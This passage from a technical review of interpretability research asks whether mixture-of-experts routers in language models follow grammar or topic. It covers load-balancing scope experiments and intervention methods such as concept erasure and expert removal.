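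It is unclear whether the rest is closely related to punctuation or completely unrelated for these two experts. It could be unrelated, judging by the experts that Lasy and colleagues describe. The sample also came from English text, and an expert that receives mainly commas there may do something else in code or Chinese. A safer description would give the layer, the kind of text and both percentages.

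### The same tokens in different kinds of text

A test of topic has to hold the words fixed, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* describes one. It concerns the neurons inside experts. The researchers scored each neuron's importance to a group of texts:

importance = ‖w‖ · √( Σ (p · a)² ), over all tokens in the group

Here a is the neuron's response to a token, ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron scales and adds to the hidden state, and p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, which is zero if the router does not select that expert. A neuron can therefore score high because it responds strongly or because the router often selects its expert.

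For each group of texts, the researchers selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer. Across the six models, the sets from two samples of the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 percent on average. Sets from different groups overlapped by only 15 to 24 percent, and random sets would overlap by about 6 percent. Format also affected the overlap. When one set came from ordinary text and the other from multiple-choice questions on the same subject, the overlap averaged 35 percent across four cut-offs. The study's "domains" therefore combine subject, language and format. The difference between groups remained large when the researchers compared only texts with the same format.

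They then recalculated the scores using only the 6 to 11 vocabulary entries that occurred in every sample. In OLMoE, the results were:

| Tokens counted in OLMoE | Overlap, same group (%) | Overlap, different groups (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.3 | 23.7 | 50.7 |
| Only those shared by all samples | 85.7 | 48.2 | 37.4 |

The overlap between different groups doubled, which means much of the original difference between them came from their vocabulary. But 73.9 percent of the gap remained, and in the other five models 82.5 to 90.6 percent did. Tokens that occur in English conversation, Chinese text and code are probably punctuation marks, digits or spaces. They have nearly the same grammatical role everywhere, yet the neurons that matter for them depend on the kind of text.

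The control uses the same list of tokens for every group but doesn't match their proportions. If most of the shared tokens in code are line breaks and most in chat are commas, the important neurons will differ between the two groups even if each token always activates the same neurons. Giving each token on the list equal weight in every group would remove this problem.

The remaining gap is also weak evidence about expert paths by themselves, since a comma in a medical text might go to different experts than a comma in code, or to the same experts but activate different neurons there. To separate these two effects, the researchers calculated how much the sets would overlap if topic affected only which experts the router used, and the neurons within each expert kept the same ranking in every group. With all tokens counted, the overlap between groups would be 29 to 49 percent, compared with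 the observed 15 to 24 percent. In OLMoE, it would be 40 percent instead of 24.

Some of that shortfall is sampling noise, because even two samples of the same group do not overlap completely. Multiplying the expected figures by the overlap within a group would allow for this, though it probably corrects too much. OLMoE's expected figure would fall from 40 to about 30 percent, still well above the observed 24. In Qwen3.5, the remaining difference would be only about one point. Topic therefore seems to affect which neurons are used inside experts as well as which experts are chosen, so two tokens with identical expert paths may still use different neurons. The size of the effect inside experts is uncertain and probably depends on the model.

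### Function words that carry a topic

Topic could influence the routing of "the" only if the hidden state of "the" contains information about the topic. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* tests this with 928 medical research abstracts from 15 specialties, such as oncology and cardiology. For each abstract, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all determiners, pronouns and prepositions, and, separately, those of all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the specialty from one average or the other.

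Content words indicated the specialty well from the earliest layers, as expected for words like "tumor". Function words were much less accurate at first, but their accuracy rose steeply around layer 19 in both models, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa, until they were almost as informative as content words. In ModernBERT, the determiners' nearest neighbors among the hidden states also changed around this layer, which the researchers take as a sign that determiners absorb meaning from the words they combine with.

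An average over a whole abstract can be much more informative than a single word. If each function word carried a faint signal about the specialty along with independent noise, averaging a hundred of them would make the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise. The result therefore does not show that one can identify the specialty from a single "the". Training a classifier on single tokens would test this.

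The researchers tested only encoders. They left out models that read from left to right because "the" comes before its noun in English, so its hidden state in those models cannot reflect the noun's meaning. That makes sense for studying how function words gain meaning, but a router needs only a sign of the general topic. By the middle of an abstract, the earlier sentences will usually have revealed the specialty. *LLM-Microscope* found that in left-to-right models, the hidden states of determiners and prepositions retain a lot of information about the preceding text. Routers in those models could therefore use information about the topic even at "the", particularly in later layers. This would help explain OLMoE's expert for function words in software licenses.

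### Components for code and arithmetic in dense models

Models without experts also process different kinds of text with different components. Ferrando and Voita used the importance measure described earlier to compare Llama 2-7B's attention heads and feed-forward networks on general web text, code, sentences in four languages, and addition and subtraction problems. Some heads that contributed almost nothing on web text were among the most important for addition. Code, arithmetic and non-English text used largely different heads from one another. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though a few were active for only one of the two. No head was specific to a single non-English language, and Ferrando and Voita suspect this is because the model saw too little text in each.

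They also examined what these heads can add to a hidden state by splitting a head's learned transformation into its strongest output directions and listing the vocabulary entries that each direction promotes. For one code head, these included forms of "return" and "function". Another promoted terms related to Apple devices, Java and Android. Two heads that were active in non-English text promoted words in several other languages, along with names such as "Sydney" and "Queensland".

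Function words formed clusters by word class in this same model. The two results are compatible because the map of word classes used only web text. A map that also included code and Russian might have separated those kinds of text first, then word classes within them. However, code and arithmetic contain distinctive tokens, and Ferrando and Voita did not compare the same token in different kinds of text, so a head that responds to digits would look like an arithmetic head in their data.

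### Grammar, topic, or both at different grains

The evidence that routers sort tokens by grammar is strongest within ordinary English. Routers concentrate punctuation on particular experts more than any other class, and they separate function words from equally common content words, at least in Ternovtsii and Bilak's small models. Changing the subject of a text hardly affects the overall share of tokens that each of Mixtral's experts receives. A router that sorted tokens by word class would produce the same result if the texts had similar mixes of classes.

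Anyone who holds this view has to explain why a plain dictionary predicts word classes better than expert paths do, and why the colon takes different paths in Python and in times of day. A different mix of word classes could explain some of OLMoE's preferences for certain kinds of text, but not why the same punctuation mark is routed differently in two contexts.

Supporters of the topic explanation can point to such cases, including "apple", which uses increasingly different experts in everyday text and code at higher layers. Preferences found in one set of documents also reappeared in another, and topic can strongly affect particular tokens even when the averages are flat. But an expert's most predictive latents cover about 11 groups of meanings, while a subject expert's should cover one. Supporters also need to show that an effect comes from topic and not from language, format or the preceding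 few words. Topic also does not explain why most of the punctuation in a varied sample of English goes to two of 16 experts.

A third possibility is that routers follow both word class and topic, at different levels of detail. With four experts, a router could use one for nouns in code, one for nouns in prose, one for punctuation in code and one for punctuation in prose. Each choice would then reveal both the word class and the kind of text. Real routers can also make such combined distinctions, though some can make more than others. In each layer, Mixtral can choose two of eight experts in 28 ways, or less than 5 bits of information, while OLMoE can choose eight of 64 in about 4.4 billion ways, or 32 bits. Some of the labels for OLMoE's experts combine word class and topic in this way. Routing could also change with depth, following the word itself in the first layers and more of its context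 in the middle ones. Topic could also determine which neurons an expert uses after the router has chosen it.

This third view fits most of the evidence, but partly because almost any mixture of preferences would count as "both". One expert, for example, combines C preprocessor directives with herbs and spices, which share neither a word class nor a topic. Superposed specialization allows for that, but it does not predict which subjects an expert will combine.

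Conditional mutual information could distinguish these views, as in the earlier example of the code expert and the punctuation expert. If routing follows both topic and word class, the choice of expert should help predict the word class when the topic is known, and the topic when the word class is known. These two quantities may peak at different layers. None of these studies measures both in the same model. One could do so by tagging the English parts of the Pile and logging which experts are chosen, preferably with the word held fixed as well, since word identity alone could make both quantities positive.

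## Training experiments: how load balancing changes what routers follow

Whether a router follows grammar or topic may depend on how its developers spread tokens evenly across the experts. Most use the load-balancing penalty from the background section, which is a strength setting times N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of the tokens and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. Developers must also choose which tokens to count, and this choice is called the balancing scope. The tokens can come from one sequence (a stretch of training text, often several thousand tokens long), a small batch of a few sequences, or the global batch, which is all the text the model processes between two updates of its weights.

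Small batches are common because developers split each global batch across many processors, and most open-source training programs calculate the penalty separately on each processor and then average the results (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Demons in the Detail*). A processor may hold only a few sequences at a time, often from a single kind of text.

### What a batch of legal text allows

Suppose a model has two experts and sends each token to one of them with full confidence. One processor holds a batch of legal text and another holds a batch of program code of the same size. If the router sends all the legal text to expert 1 and all the code to expert 2, the penalty calculated within each batch is 2 · (1 · 1 + 0 · 0) = 2, the maximum. Calculated over both batches together, the penalty is 2 · (½ · ½ + ½ · ½) = 1, the minimum, because each expert receives half of the tokens.

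Now suppose the router sends content words to expert 1, and function words and punctuation to expert 2. If content words make up half of each text, the penalty is 1 at either scope.

| How the router divides tokens | Penalty within each batch | Penalty over both batches |
|---|---|---|
| By topic | 2 | 1 |
| By word class, 50:50 in both texts | 1 | 1 |
| By word class, 60:40 in one text and 40:60 in the other | 1.04 | 1 |

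The last row accounts for variation in the mix of word classes between texts, which has very little effect here. Small-batch balancing should therefore discourage a division by topic but still allow one by word class, because almost every text contains nouns and commas. The claim about word class is an inference, since none of the balancing experiments below measures it.

Small-batch balancing favors routing by any feature that varies within a text, including but not limited to word class. For example, almost every text contains "the" and "of", so a router that gave each word an arbitrary expert would also incur little penalty.

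### Balancing over more text

Qiu and colleagues tested how the balancing scope affects whether routers follow topic. They trained models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters on 120 or 400 billion tokens of multilingual, mathematical and general text. To widen the scope, the processors exchange their expert counts before they calculate the penalty. This takes little communication because each processor sends only one number per expert.

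They then counted how often the models used each expert for different kinds of text. With small-batch balancing, most experts were used equally often on English literature, and no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Different kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, but few of these were also among the most-used experts for code.

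These texts also differ in vocabulary, but both models read the same texts, so vocabulary alone can't explain the contrast between the two settings. The scope of load balancing changed the routing, even if the routers did not become sensitive to topic itself. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relies mainly on how often each expert was selected.

The models also predicted text better with a larger scope. In the smallest model, perplexity fell from 8.17 to 8.04 when the scope grew from 4 to 512 sequences. To check whether this was just because more tokens give a steadier estimate of fᵢ, Qiu and colleagues calculated fᵢ from a random sample of the global batch that was no larger than a small batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of text rather than the amount. Weakening the small-batch penalty to an eighth of its strength hardly helped, giving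 a perplexity of 8.16.

The scope matters most early in training. In another set of runs, each 100,000 steps long, Qiu and colleagues changed it partway through:

| Balancing scope | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 sequences throughout | 7.383 |
| 2 sequences, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2 sequences, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 sequences throughout | 7.199 |
| 512 sequences, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

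Switching after a tenth of training brought only about half the possible gain. Qiu and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that routing settles early. The final setting may therefore be a poor guide to the conditions under which the router learned.

### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek's developers saw a similar effect with a different balancing method, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). The method adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score sᵢ, and the router picks the k experts with the largest sᵢ + bᵢ. The bias affects only the choice of experts, not the weights of their outputs. After each training step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. It measures the load over the whole batch, so a batch of mixed text can be balanced even if each topic has its own experts.

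The developers compared two 16-billion-parameter models on three parts of the Pile. One balanced the load across experts with a penalty within each sequence, and the other used biases. Experts in the model with biases specialized more by kind of text.

These models differed in both the method and the scope of load balancing. To separate the two, the developers trained smaller models, some with a balancing penalty over the whole batch. The table gives the smaller models' prediction error on new text.

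| Balancing method | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Biases, whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Penalty, whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The whole-batch penalty performed as well as the biases, so the performance gain probably comes from balancing over the whole batch rather than within each sequence. This scope may also explain the specialization, but the developers showed expert use by kind of text only for the two 16-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-V3 itself mixes the two scopes, because it combines the biases with a very weak penalty within each sequence.

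### A testbed with eight languages

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) varied the method, scope and strength of load balancing across 98 small models in *MoE Routing Testbed*. To give the experts an obvious way to divide the training text, they used equal amounts of Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their basic model has one layer with 32 experts, enough for four per language, and uses four experts for each token.

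To check that this division is good, they built a reference router that assigns experts by language. It did badly when it assigned every token this way, because digits, punctuation and names occur in several languages. The best version assigned experts by language only for the half of the tokens whose language a classifier could identify most confidently, and let the router choose freely for the rest. It predicted text better than any of the learned routers.

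Falke and colleagues measured specialization by routing purity:

purity = average over experts of (tokens from the expert's most common language / all its tokens)

An expert that receives 70 German tokens out of 100 contributes 0.7, and one that receives all eight languages equally contributes 0.125. They also measured utilization, which is 1 when every expert receives the same number of tokens.

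When the scope was one sequence, which was always in a single language, weakening the penalty raised purity and lowered utilization by a similar amount. With scopes of up to 64 sequences, a model could score well on both. Results differed much less between the four balancing methods, which included the penalty and the biases, than between scopes. Some training programs also cap the number of tokens an expert may accept from a small batch and leave the excess unprocessed. Strict caps prevented specialization.

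Most of these languages share few characters, so a router that only recognized tokens could reach high purity without being sensitive to subject matter. The testbed doesn't measure word class either. The purity score leaves out tokens the classifier could not place confidently, such as punctuation and digits, which are the most useful for studying grammar. One could check whether commas in Hebrew and Hindi go to the same experts, and whether that changes with the scope.

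Falke and colleagues also trained 9.6-billion-parameter models on an ordinary mix of English text. Larger scopes again improved prediction, especially for mathematics and scientific papers, although expert use was similarly even in all the models. This text has no reference router, so the result confirms the benefit to performance but not the rise in purity.

### Directions that a whole batch shares

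Wang and colleagues, who proved the limit on how differently a router can score similar hidden states, also offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of scope. Their Proposition 2 splits each hidden state in a batch into a part μ that all the tokens share and a part ξᵢ that is specific to the token:

xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where the ξᵢ average to zero

The router's scores are then W·μ + W·ξᵢ. If W·μ is larger for expert 1 than for the other experts, it raises expert 1's score relative to theirs for every token in the batch.

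The proof uses a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and an even split:

L = ‖ average of softmax(W·xᵢ) − 1/N ‖²

For scores close to zero, softmax is almost linear:

softmax(z) ≈ 1/N + (z − mean of z) / N

Averaging over the batch cancels the ξᵢ and leaves:

L ≈ ‖ W·μ − mean of W·μ ‖² / N²

This is smallest when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, because then μ doesn't affect which experts the router chooses. Balancing therefore pushes the router to ignore directions that all the tokens share.

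In a batch of legal text, μ includes whatever marks the text as legal, so the penalty discourages the router from using that information. In the next batch, μ may mark the text as medical. Wang and colleagues suggest that these constant changes prevent the router from finding informative directions, which would explain the results of Qiu and colleagues. In a varied global batch, only some tokens are legal, so the topic belongs to ξᵢ and can still affect routing. The difference between a noun and a comma belongs to ξᵢ at any scope, though this is again an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not discuss word class here.

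The proof covers a router trained only to balance its load. Real routers also have to help predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect them to respond less to the shared directions without ignoring them completely. They compared existing models instead of training new ones. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, the hidden states within a text grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, because the router responds less to the shared direction. Two models trained without a penalty, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, did not show this weaker response.

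This may be because a bias can cancel an expert's head start without any change to W. But these two models also used a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), and in Trinity Mini the hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

### Was Mixtral built from a dense model?

Two aspects of training may explain why topic had so little effect on Mixtral's expert shares. Qiu and colleagues attribute such results partly to small-batch balancing. Wang and colleagues suggest in passing that Mixtral's weak specialization is probably due to sparse upcycling, in which developers copy the feed-forward network of a trained dense model into every expert and then continue training. The experts start out identical, so at first it makes no difference which one processes a legal text, and they may never become very different.

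Neither group tested its explanation on Mixtral. *OpenMoE* used the same suspected origin to explain why Mixtral did not send each token to a few fixed experts. Both observations would fit if Mixtral's experts were only weakly specialized in every respect. So would Antoine and colleagues' finding that only one of their six models had experts with a more ordinary mix of word classes than Mixtral's, although a layer with just eight experts has little room for narrow ones. Training four models, with and without upcycling at both scopes, would distinguish the two explanations.

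### The closest test of word class

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) came closest to comparing grammatical routing under two kinds of training. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens. In the ordinary model, each token could go to any of 127 experts. In the EMO model, a document's tokens could go only to a limited pool, the experts with the highest average probability over that document. The size of the pool varied at random between documents.

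The researchers sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, then described each cluster. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names, definite articles and copula verbs (forms of "to be"). EMO's clusters included health, US politics and film reviews. The two models scored similarly on general benchmarks, so a change in the training rule can make routing look topical instead of grammatical without much loss of performance.

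The study did not use part-of-speech tags, and some of the grammatical clusters may be little more than single words, such as "the" for definite articles. The two models differed in the document pools but had the same balancing scope. The paper implies that this scope was global, since it lists small-batch balancing among the outdated features of the earlier OLMoE. If so, routing that looks grammatical can persist under global balancing, and a larger scope allows experts to divide by topic but does not force them to.

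### Reporting the training setting

*The Expert Strikes Back* describes two camps among researchers. One holds that experts specialize in broad subjects and cites studies of DeepSeek's models and OLMoE. The other holds that experts mainly handle surface syntax and cites studies of OpenMoE and Mixtral.

Differences in training may explain part of this disagreement. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process pictures and text, notes that OpenMoE used small-batch balancing, Qwen3 used a global penalty, and DeepSeek-V3 used biases. OLMoE does not fit this explanation well, because its router tends to send particular kinds of text to particular experts despite small-batch balancing, though differences in vocabulary may partly account for this.

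A finding that routers follow syntax and not topic may therefore hold only for a particular training setting. Researchers should report the balancing method and its scope alongside the finding, including any change of scope during training, any cap on tokens per expert, and how the developers packed documents into sequences. Documents in the English text that Falke and colleagues used average 1,650 tokens, so one sequence of 8,192 tokens could cover five different subjects or only one, depending on the packing.

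No published study appears to have measured word-class routing in models that differ only in balancing scope. Researchers could do this by running tagged English text through the paired models that Qiu and colleagues trained, then comparing them on the two conditional measures proposed in the previous section. A larger scope might replace grammatical divisions with topical ones, or it might add topical divisions to the grammatical ones. Each balancing scope would need several training runs, because changing only the random seed greatly altered the results in Gopinath and colleagues' English-German models.

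## Intervening on routes and grammatical information

We can't tell whether a model needs a route just by observing it. An intervention changes something inside the model while the input text stays the same. Researchers can remove information about word class from the hidden states, or send tokens to different experts, and see how the output changes. If the model uses what they changed for grammar, it should get worse at tasks that depend on word class, such as making a verb agree with its subject, but stay about as good at unrelated tasks, such as naming a capital city. Researchers have to check both kinds of task, because damage to almost any part of a model makes its predictions worse.

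### Removing word class from BERT

The earliest of these experiments used dense models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT needs information about word class to predict words. They began with an ordinary linear probe. Its weights w, scaled to length 1, point in a direction along which the hidden state h reveals the class. They subtracted the part of h that lies in this direction:

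h′ = h − (w·h)·w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 2, so h′ = h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). Then w·h′ is zero, and the probe can learn nothing from it. A new probe can usually find the class in some other direction, so the researchers trained another, removed its directions too, and continued until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common class. For 12 coarse tags, they had to remove 264 directions from hidden states of 768 numbers.

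Editing BERT's last layer in this way lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. Adding the correct tags to the edited states and retraining the output step fully restored accuracy, which suggests that the missing tags caused most of the drop.

BERT could see the word it was predicting in this test, so it mostly had to copy. Elazar and colleagues also hid each word and made BERT guess it from the context. Accuracy then fell from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, compared with 54.6 for random directions. The loss was very uneven:

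| Hidden word | Original accuracy (%) | Random directions removed | Word class removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Punctuation | 80.7 | 81.0 | 47.0 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Elazar and colleagues conclude that word class matters much more for predicting closed-class words than open-class ones. The small size of closed classes could also explain this result. Most conjunctions are "and", "or" or "but", so the directions that separate conjunctions from other words are nearly the same as those that identify these three. Removing those directions may delete the word along with its class. Nouns are so varied that removing what they have in common still leaves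 most of the difference between "river" and "table".

The same study found information that a probe could read but BERT did not use. The probe could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information from the last layer did not make BERT any worse at predicting words.

### More precise erasure

Removing hundreds of directions also removes much that has nothing to do with grammar. For a finer set of 45 tags, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions, and even removing a similar number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5 percent.

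*LEACE* (2023) describes a method that needs far fewer. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a word's class if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. The method therefore makes the class averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions in which the class averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling.

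Suppose a model represents each word with two uncorrelated numbers, nouns average (2, 1), verbs average (−2, 1), and the two classes are equally common. LEACE sets the first number to its overall average, 0, and leaves the second alone, so a noun at (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). For 18 tags, LEACE removes only 17 directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with the original method, LEACE, and mean projection, a simpler method that also uses class averages. The table gives accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1 percent before any edit.

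| Method | Coarse tags removed | Random control | Fine tags removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, 2020 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Repeated probes, 2025 rerun | 73.0 | 90.2 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

For coarse tags, the loss shrank from 32 points in the original study to 4 with LEACE, so most of the original damage probably came from the method. In the rerun with fine tags, the old method took 765 projections, nearly as many as there are numbers in the hidden state, and removing random directions hurt even more than removing word class. With LEACE and mean projection, removing word class always did more harm than removing random directions, so its effect does seem to be real.

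LEACE again greatly reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners but hardly changed its accuracy on nouns and verbs. This breakdown by class is based on very few words. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 34 determiners, of which BERT predicted 30 correctly before the edit and 7 after.

### Erasing word class at every layer

If researchers edit only one layer, later layers may rebuild the missing information from the context. *LEACE* therefore erased word class from the input to every layer of several left-to-right models. It started at the lowest layer and fitted each edit to the hidden states produced by the earlier edits. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the error of a method that uses only token frequencies.

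| Model | Original | Random directions erased | Word class erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on word-class information. But after the edits, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a method that ignores context. Losing word-class information alone shouldn't stop a model from giving common words like "the" a high probability, so the edits must have done other damage.

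Some of that damage may come from properties that correlate with word class. Function words are much more frequent than content words, so the directions between their averages, which LEACE removes, probably carry information about frequency too. The random control doesn't account for this, because a few random directions out of thousands usually carry very little information. A better control would be to give each word an arbitrary tag, as Hewitt and Liang did, and erase those tags with the same method.

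### How far to trust an erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a case in which LEACE lowered the accuracy of predicting a binary property only from 88.0 to 84.5 percent. Later layers are nonlinear, so they might also recover such information. Methods that only weaken a signal guarantee even less, because a newly trained linear classifier can compensate for a shrunken number by giving it more weight, as *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out.

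*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results. LEACE removed nearly all linearly readable traces of syntactic relations from models for translation and sentence parsing, while word-for-word translation became only slightly worse.

There is a more basic problem with removal, because a word without a class is not something a model ever meets. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing a property with swapping its value. Their test was subject-verb agreement in BERT, in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. They scored how completely each edit changed the subject's number (singular or plural) and how well it preserved the number of the other noun, "keys". They then combined the two scores in the same way as precision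 and recall:

| Edit to BERT's last layer | Completeness | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove number (repeated probes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Swap singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Both edits, swapping a noun's number and removing it, used the same underlying classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that swapping works better because English has sentences with "boys" but none with a noun that lacks number. The argument applies equally to word class. Changing "drink" from a noun to a verb gives a state the model has learned to process, but removing its class may not.

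### Removing experts

Interventions on expert paths have a different weakness: other experts can hide the effect. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether routing statistics predict how much an expert matters in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 positions for each statistic and layer, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. None of the four statistics, which included how often the router uses an expert and how strong the expert's output is, reliably predicted which removal would do more harm.

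In OLMoE, they also removed seven of a token's eight active experts at a single layer. This raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) at the layers they tested in the first two thirds of the model, and by 0.431 nats at the last layer. An early expert could therefore receive most of the punctuation and still be dispensable. Even if removing it changes nothing, its role could still involve grammar, because the remaining experts or later layers may have made up for the loss.

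*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports the strictest test of this kind, though not on word class. In Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer, the researchers chose 16 experts for each of six subjects and languages. They fixed the choices and the criteria before removing anything. Removing a set had to harm its own subject or language more than removing 16 random experts did, and harm any other subject or language at most a third as much.

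Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Removing them raised the error on Arabic by 1.80 nats, compared with a threshold of 0.64 from the random removals, and the error on English by 0.43. But Arabic has its own script, so even this result may reflect the tokens more than the language. The Spanish experts passed on one collection of texts and were borderline on another. The mathematics experts passed or failed depending on whether the researchers scored the probability of the correct solution or the model's answers. The results of a similar study of "noun experts" would likely also depend on the choice of texts and scores.

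### Steering toward an expert

Ternovtsii and Bilak, whose small models separated function words from equally common content words, also intervened on those models' routes. Their router picks the experts closest to a token in a shared space, so they could steer a token by moving its position toward a chosen expert c:

new position = normalize(position + λ·c)

The strength λ was 1 in the main tests. The researchers chose experts by the words each expert's output promotes, then measured how much more likely those kinds of words became.

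| Expert's words | Change in probability | Prompts with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Time words ("before", "after") | +321% (median) | 98% of 44 |
| Small integers | +84% | 90% of 20 |
| Auxiliary verbs ("was", "had", "were") | +14% | 75% of 20 |

These are relative changes, so a 14 percent increase would raise a probability of 0.10 to 0.114. The only word class in the table has by far the weakest effect, and the evidence for that effect is also weak. If steering had no consistent effect, there would still be about a 2 percent chance of seeing an increase on 15 or more of the 20 prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered toward seven of the expert clusters that their program found and describe two as confirmed. With seven attempts, the chance of getting at least one result this good by luck is about 14 percent.

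The experiment also concerns the word the model predicts rather than the word it reads. When the router made more use of an expert that promotes "was", the model became more likely to predict "was". That doesn't show that the router sends auxiliaries to that expert.

Blocking experts gave more selective results for some meanings. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 33.7 percent, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. But each layer has 1,024 experts and uses only a few of them for each token, so the random expert was almost certainly unused. A fair comparison would block another expert that the router had selected.

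These interventions are easier to interpret than they would be in other models because each expert reads a single number from the hidden state and adds a multiple of a single fixed vector. An expert in Mixtral or OLMoE, by contrast, has many neurons, which can promote different words in different contexts. The steering also worked with an ordinary router, but again only in a very small model.

### A router for whole sequences

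Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, put a router inside attention instead of choosing between experts. In a model with 433 million parameters, each attention head has four learned directions d, and the router decides how much of each to remove from the head's output o:

o′ = o − Σ r · (o·d) · d

When r is 1, this is the projection Elazar and colleagues used, and when r is 0, it leaves the direction unchanged. Taylor labeled each direction by the words it promotes and found 25 associated with articles. Overriding the router's settings for them lowered the probability of an article as the next word by 6.2 percent in 50 sequences. Taylor does not report the effect of overriding 25 other directions, so some of this drop may not be specific to articles.

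Swapping the router's settings between code and prose raised the loss by 5.5 in the early layers and by less than 0.2 in the late ones. Taylor concludes that early layers adapt to the kind of text, while late layers always suppress much the same grammatical material, such as articles and punctuation. The late settings still matter, because switching off routing at layer 9 alone raised perplexity from 15.0 to 57.6.

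This router cannot route by word class, however, because it averages the hidden states of the whole sequence and makes one decision for all of its tokens. In Taylor's formula, the average also includes later tokens. If the model was trained that way, the router could have given it information about the words it had to predict, and the model might depend on routing partly for that reason. All the results for this model come from a single training run, and Taylor did not test any grammatical task.

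### Driver experts and their trigger words

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for experts with an unusually large influence on the output of Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. They altered an expert's routing score and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

effect = KL(original predictions ‖ predictions after the change)

Hu and colleagues call the most influential experts "driver experts", and those that the router selects often and confidently for one kind of task "domain experts". In DeepSeek-MoE, raising the weights of driver experts increased accuracy on mathematics problems from 84.6 to 86.8 percent, and lowering them reduced it to 75.8 percent. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen experts of similar weight.

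They then listed words associated with each kind of expert:

| Task | Domain experts | Driver experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | revolution, hypertension, treaty | what, how, because, therefore |
| Mathematics | average, multiple, percent, sum | sum, minimum, average, maximum |
| Emotions in dialogue | dumped, fossil, hot, clean, food | dumped, crazy, panic, jealous, theory |

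Hu and colleagues conclude that driver experts are more often associated with function words. Their examples support this only for the knowledge questions. In the other two tasks, the driver words are content words, and some also appear on the domain list. Even "what", "because" and "therefore" don't belong to one word class. A word's position in the sentence is another possible explanation, because tokens near the start of a sentence activated driver experts more often, and questions often begin with "what" or "how".

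Changing the routing scores shows that an expert affects the output, but this study's word lists come from observing which tokens the router sends to each expert. Showing that these experts' effect depends on the word "because" would require changing their routing weights at that word alone.

### What a decisive test would need

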